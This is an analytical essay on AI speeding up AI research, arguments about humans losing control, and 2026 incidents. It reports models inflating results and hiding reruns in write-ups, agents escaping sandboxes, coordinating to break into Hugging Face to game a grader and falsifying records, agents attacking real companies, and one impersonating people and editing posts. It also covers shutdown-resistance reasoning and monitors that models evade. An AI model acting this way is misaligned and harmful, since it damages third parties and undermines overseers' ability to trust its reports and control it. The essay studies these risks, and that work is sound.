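The model's biggest omission is computing power. It represents research as thinking alone, but AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips and take time. Suppose the wait for results means that doubling capability makes research only √2 (about 1.4) times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, which gave an explosion in the table, every doubling now takes 12 months.

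OpenAI's account of its research points to the same limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists hard-to-automate tasks and computing power as possible constraints, and notes that computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but by then the company had more computing power and was also making greater use of its coding agent, Codex, so the record cannot be attributed to AI alone.

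### Choosing experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill, called experimental research taste, on eight new AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every run, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

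Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true lead could be slight or large. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

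This measure shows how soon a model matches the best human attempt, but not how much it improves afterwards. The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, without accelerating. Models are quickly getting faster at matching a good researcher's final result, but their lead is growing at the same rate as before.

To illustrate what the faster trend could mean, Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, an existing tool for forecasting AI progress. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste is enough to sustain runaway progress, rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that the tasks represent real frontier research. They deliberately chose tasks that were easy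 to check and gave quick feedback, which are the conditions that suit AI best.

### Finding new ideas

The models did much worse when they had to invent a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

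Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best scores. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If chance varies scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will on average exceed the method's true score by almost 1.9 points. Both models identified the problem in their recorded reasoning, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the extra runs. Epoch's researchers had to check everything by hand, which offsets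 some of the time AI research is supposed to save.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, and Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several poor results. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. However, the test covers only one invention, and they expect later models to do better because progress over the past year has been very fast.

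Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less specific goals in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a publishable paper on each. The agent had six days, full internet access, $3,000 of model use and further credit for chips. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

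The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had proposed directions similar to those of the human researchers but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed its drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

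The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. But the agent also ignored explicit instructions, such as those on length, and whether it followed those doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste.

The three studies suggest that AI does worse as the goal gets less clear. TasteVal supplied a problem and a score, Epoch supplied a score but asked for a new idea, and Kirgis and colleagues left the agent to decide what counted as an answer. Part of the difference may be due to the models' ages, because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the main tests of the other two studies.

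*IdeaTaste*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, also offers evidence on how well AI chooses research ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence than a failed experiment, since a proposal may be good even if nobody pursued it.

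AI may not need great originality to speed up research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran AI agents on a benchmark for training a model more efficiently. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, but some made progress by combining techniques similar to known ones. A company that can try thousands of modest improvements might move much faster even if people still supply most of the big ideas.

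### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up in practice comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously would have in about two, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year.

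Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It is loose, since other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

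Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions are not a reason to think that Anthropic dictated the finding.

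A doubled pace could be a one-off gain or the start of runaway acceleration. If AI has made coding take almost no human effort but changed little else, the gain could level off, as the arithmetic about the human share of the work implies. If each new model raises the pace again, the gain will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that compounding acceleration, extrapolated naively, would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But the faster pace has lasted only about a year, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part at the start. The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company,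 but it does not establish that r is above 1.

### Proposals to limit the loop

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (quoted in The Decoder). By September some people outside the companies wanted immediate limits. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute think tank, Brakel (2026) supported UN human rights chief Volker Türk's call for countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in ways to verify how AI hardware is used, so that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future agreement. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Brakel welcomed this as a first step but thought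 it insufficient.

Inspectors would need to know what to look for. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's figures show that the company has already met it.

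The disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so better measurement may not come soon. Anthropic has an early warning threshold too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by mid-July, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

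OpenAI's thresholds depend more on what a model can do. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached "High". Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document does not mention Sol's part in post-training Luna, although that seems to be the sort of work the threshold is about.

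A limit could instead apply to how a company organises its research. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. One such rule might require a person to approve every change to the training of the next model. Inspectors could check that without estimating the pace of progress. But approval does little to help if the person relies on the AI's own account of its work. In Epoch's test, a reviewer who trusted either model's write-ups would have approved methods that did almost nothing.

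## The argument that people could lose control

A person who approves an AI's work without being able to judge it has authority over the AI but little control of it. Two papers from 2026 propose what else control requires.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. The goals must also depend on somebody acting, which excludes events such as the sunrise. Control has four requirements, which a heating system illustrates. Someone must be able to choose a temperature and change it later. The system must continuously sense the temperature, decide what to do and act. It must be strong and quick enough to cope with its surroundings, which rules out a small heater in a blizzard and a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Finally, its parts must work towards the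 same end, unlike a heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures in one room.

By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If fake evidence made with AI swamped the courts, judges could no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though no AI would be running the trials.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control from the developer's point of view. Developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Perfect alignment would prevent this but isn't strictly necessary, because safeguards might contain a system with the wrong goals. Strict obedience isn't the aim, because a system that takes every order literally can do harm, and no system can fully obey the order "disobey me". At the other extreme, a system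 that acts on its own view of what people would approve of, without waiting for instructions, is no longer under their control, even if it guesses well.

Losses of control also differ in severity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes three grades proposed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A "deviation" causes harm without national consequences. A "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, and a "strict" one is maximally severe and permanent. The argument that AI could cause a strict loss of control has five premises:

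1. Developers will build very capable AI agents and give them goals.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that keeps its options open, gathers resources and avoids shutdown.
4. A sufficiently capable agent could act on this despite the people overseeing it.
5. Competitors will deploy such agents anyway.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument has six premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets them out, then challenges the reasoning behind two of them. In the version above, the first four premises explain how an agent could escape human direction, and the fifth explains why people might still use such an agent.

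### Capable agents with goals

Companies already sell AI agents and have a commercial reason to make them more independent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that an AI system that can carry out complex plans by itself is potentially very valuable because it can replace human labour. One that stops for approval at every step saves its owner much less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, goes further in *The Problem* (2024) and considers it very likely that a superintelligence would behave in a goal-directed way.

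Some philosophers doubt that AI agents will have goals in the sense the argument requires. Theorists usually model an agent as maximising a single quantity, whereas a language model may work towards different things in different conversations. But the argument requires only that an agent keep working towards the same end throughout a long task. A company that asks an agent to run a factory for a year needs it to do this despite breakdowns, late deliveries and bad advice. An agent that does so has a goal for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. Of the five premises, this one has the most support, because developers are trying to make it true.

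### Whether training produces the intended goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not bring good values with it. Under his "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A system could use this skill to cure cancer or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Even if there are objective moral truths, Bostrom argued, a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever makes people respond to them. If he is right, mistakes in training matter more, because a capable system would not necessarily see that its goals were bad and change them.

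Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and so turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Decision theory treats what an agent knows and what it wants as separate variables, but this modelling choice does not show that real minds work that way. A system that learns from human writing might pick up human values along with human knowledge.

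This objection is about which goals are likely, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about which are possible. He said explicitly that the thesis doesn't address how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. The thesis implies that intelligence alone wouldn't make a superintelligence good, but it gives no reason to expect bad goals. The case for expecting them depends on how training works.

Training can go wrong in two main ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Or developers may reward the right thing while the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

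Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to matter. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything. The classic examples involve simple systems, and Thorstad expects models trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

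GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what people value, but the premise is about what guides a system's actions. A con artist understands honesty but still deceives people. In Epoch's test of AI research, Claude Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was fishing for good scores, then continued to do it. A system with dangerous goals could also give the reassuring answer, and Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly tell them so.

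These replies support the premise as worded, since training clearly doesn't produce the intended goals *reliably*, but they don't show that the errors will be catastrophic. Tarsney, who defends part of the wider argument, also thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. The weakest point in the case is the step from some misalignment to enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Why different goals could lead to similar behaviour

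Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar sub-goals. A robot that fetches coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if it does not value its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to fetch tea, because then it would fetch less coffee. Money, information and computing power help with almost any task.

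Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that machines would have any drive to dominate. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people and some other animals have this drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI has no such evolutionary history, so in their view people who fear a machine takeover are projecting human nature onto machines.

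Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not share any human drive. He avoids the word "drive" for sub-goals because it suggests an inner urge that willpower has to resist. He points out that most people file tax returns not because they have a drive to do it, but because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want. LeCun's point about evolution removes one reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown, but an agent could still resist because shutdown would interfere with its other goals.

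A short calculation shows how the second reason works. Suppose an agent expects its goal to go better if it keeps running (value U) than if someone shuts it down (value P). If it leaves its off switch alone, someone will press the switch with probability g. If it interferes, the probability falls to f. By interfering, the agent gains

(g − f) × (U − P),

which is positive whenever U is greater than P. With g at 50%, f at 10%, U at 10 units and P at zero, the gain is 4 units. Nothing in the formula represents fear, ambition or dislike of people.

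The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that random desires would bias an agent towards choices such as self-preservation but not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that resistance to shutdown needs no such bias. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an early shutdown makes the goal harder to achieve by definition.

However, the calculation assumes that the agent cares only about results, not how it gets them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies this assumption in a theorem by Elliott Thornley, a more general version of the same result. Suppose the agent also values obeying its operators, and interfering with the switch would lose it 5 units. It would then leave the switch alone, because it would gain only 4 units by interfering. But if its main goal were worth 1,000 units instead of 10, it would gain 400 by interfering,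 so it would do so despite the penalty of 5. Whether an agent resists shutdown therefore depends on the relative weight training gives its aims.

Most people would find more money useful, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad uses this comparison to separate three claims that are often treated as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly offer evidence for the first.

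Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to carry the highest reward, staying on is the best choice in nine cases out of ten.

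Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a closed world of harmless activities, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contains 91 states and the outside world still offers nine, the same reasoning implies that 91 out of 100 agents will choose Dreamland. If that were right, the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. A sensible agent would more likely treat all 91 states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Developers also don't choose an agent's goals at random.

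Tarsney still finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a shared sub-goal. He proves that the claim often predicts little, because there may be no way to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a billion dollars or a loyal army gives an agent more power. The claim predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because whatever the agent wants, no position is better than one that lets it bring about any outcome. The theory therefore predicts least about the weak agents that people can test safely, and more about those that would be dangerous to test. Experiments on current models can still show whether they respond to incentives to seek power at all. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, and judged loss of control "weakly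 plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

### Whether people could still stop it

An AI agent with the wrong goals and a good understanding of its situation would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Its record would then look the same as a trustworthy agent's. If it later gained access to money, computers or weapons, its overseers would discover its goals only when it no longer needed to hide them. Abilities such as hacking and persuasion would help it get that access, and its speed would give people less time to react.

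The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against this premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that capability does not automatically confer it. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, an AI system gains power only if it gets access to bank accounts, machinery or legal authority. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to stop those capabilities from turning into dangerous power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence mostly concentrate on making a powerful system safe.

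Engineers already have many ways to control an AI system. They can give it only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. They can also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. None of these methods requires the system to have good goals. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

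Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to have time to adapt. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, and they try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

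Trials on minor tasks catch systems that fail openly, such as the thieving robot, but not a system that behaves well because it is on trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, because they can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to help. But the defenders must be able to trust the AI that helps them. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI has the same problem. A person working with a superhuman system can match it only if the system cooperates, and the person may be unable to tell whether it has when the work is hard to check, as with a long-range plan.

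Slow adoption also gives less protection inside AI companies, where the most capable systems first appear. These companies already use agents in their own research, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Such an agent could affect the training of its successors years before anyone trusted it with a power station. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a related objection, that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

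Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability is different from power, and overseers can limit a system's power by controlling what it can access. But their argument does not show that people will keep restricting that access once they trust the system and it would be more profitable with fewer restrictions.

### Competition

Suppose two companies use the same agent to manage their supplies. One has an employee review every order, and the other lets the agent order by itself. If the agent is usually right, the second company moves faster and pays fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a human must approve every action, either the reviewer will start approving without really checking or a less safe competitor will win.

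Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that competition will defeat all safeguards, since audits and automatic limits cost far less than a human reviewer. Steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies once neglected safety to compete, until regulators made them pay for accidents. Among self-driving car companies, Narayanan and Kapoor found that the more careful ones did better commercially. Cruise lost its licence to operate and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

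Regulation of this kind works best when everyone can see the harm, knows who caused it and survives to write better rules. A boiler explosion meets all three conditions, but the harm from social media recommendations is hard to prove, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have acted slowly there. An agent with hidden goals would be even harder to regulate after the fact, since it might look safe until it caused an irreversible disaster. States also compete with no regulator above them, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

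The word "anyway" in the fifth premise is too strong as a general prediction, because companies hold back products when the law or their customers punish recklessness. The premise is plausible when deploying an agent brings an immediate advantage and the danger is uncertain, as would be the case with a capable agent that had passed its tests.

### Three ways to lose control

The most familiar route is active resistance, in which a system hides what it is doing, copies itself to other computers or gathers resources so that people cannot correct it. This route depends on the first four premises, including the disputed claim that a system with misaligned goals would have reason to fight humanity for them. Uuk and colleagues focus on this route because people would find it much harder to recover from a system that opposed them than from one that was merely unpredictable.

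A second way people could lose control is by gradually handing decisions to AI systems, which could happen without hostile machines or bad goals. People would hand over more and more decisions because the systems decide well and because competitors are handing over theirs. Eventually nobody would understand the decisions well enough to take them back.

A hypothetical country lets an AI system balance supply and demand on its power grid. In the first year, human operators compare the system's choices with their own and find the system's better. Over the next decade, the country connects millions of car batteries and solar panels to the grid, and the system comes to make 50,000 adjustments a minute. Five operators, each checking one adjustment a minute, would have to work nonstop for about a week to review one minute of its work. The system runs the grid so efficiently that the power company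 closes its reserve stations to save money, and the engineers who knew how to run the grid by hand retire.

Then voters elect a government that wants villages to get their power back as quickly as cities after a storm. Officials give the system the new instruction, but they cannot tell whether it has complied, because the only reports they can understand come from the system itself. They could switch it off, but that would do too much harm. Without it, the remaining staff could meet only 70% of demand, water pumps would stop, and hospitals would fall back on generators.

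The government has lost most of its control of the grid, judged by Chin and colleagues' four requirements. It can still state a goal, but it can no longer observe the results itself, and its one remaining way to intervene does too much damage. Its staff cannot match the speed or complexity of the system they oversee. The government also cannot tell whether the system's working goals still match its own. Yet the system has never disobeyed anyone, and it may be following the new instruction perfectly.

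This loss would be severe but bounded, since the country could rebuild reserve stations and train engineers over several years. It would become much harder to reverse if banks, food suppliers and the army had also come to depend on AI, because each would rely on the others' AI systems while it tried to do without its own. In work on gradual disempowerment summarised by Chin and colleagues, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want. For example, a state that raises most of its money by taxing automated companies has less need to keep its workers content. The country with the AI-run grid could have avoided this loss by keeping the old stations open and practising manual operation, but it would have had to pay for them every year to guard against a problem it had never had.

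In the third route, most of humanity would lose control of its future to a few people who control AI well. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to carry out orders. A government or company whose AI systems did that work could ignore courts, elections and strikes. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first group to build sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all its rivals with little harm to itself, perhaps by disabling their weapons. The doctrine assumes that the group can keep its AI under control, so successful alignment would not prevent this outcome and could make it easier.

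A policy that makes one way of losing control less likely can make another more likely. Keeping the most capable AI at a few closely guarded sites would make it easier to watch for a system that resists its overseers, but it would also help whoever ran those sites to dominate everyone else. Spreading the technology widely would make domination harder, but more companies and countries would have to keep their systems under control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access because they worry more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping.

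## What incidents and tests show about control

Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the evidence that AI agents might escape human control came from experiments designed to look for it. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real computers or real people. The agents were all being tested on their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test.

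### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string of text. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on its public models to measure their full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

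Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and later a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators, giving assignments to hundreds of others.

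The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers and got full marks before the attack began.

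The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. The Decoder reports that OpenAI discovered its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

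Many of the agents identified their actions as wrong. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on for the sake of the goal. Another hesitated to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

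Some agents also falsified the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all from small and obvious tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader rather than people, but a falsified record can mislead anyone who relies on it.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and too much data to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The scope they agreed with OpenAI also left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

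OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents began leaving each other notes during training on 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected software after an outage. This happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge did not know what the agents had been using the software for. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were communicating again.

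### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had resulted in attacks on three outside organisations. Claude's task was to find a flag by breaking into a fictional target. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test had left it connected to the internet.

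The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised each time that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. It had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

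Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September the company had also temporarily paused some advanced training. The company is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it concedes that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

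AISI's agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

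AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused. A mistake in the test's instructions also led the agent in some runs to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But in other runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

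The misconduct began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security alarm flagged unusual traffic. The institute shut down the tests within about an hour. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

A publicity stunt is unlikely, although the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own models, and AISI has no AI product to promote.

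### Pauses and withheld models

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards. Staff must now stop any activity that triggers a severe alert from an automated monitor, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop and report when a task is broken.

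OpenAI calculated that the safeguards it gives customers would have made a large difference. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That second result may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind. The monitors also work only if models write down what they are doing. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals.

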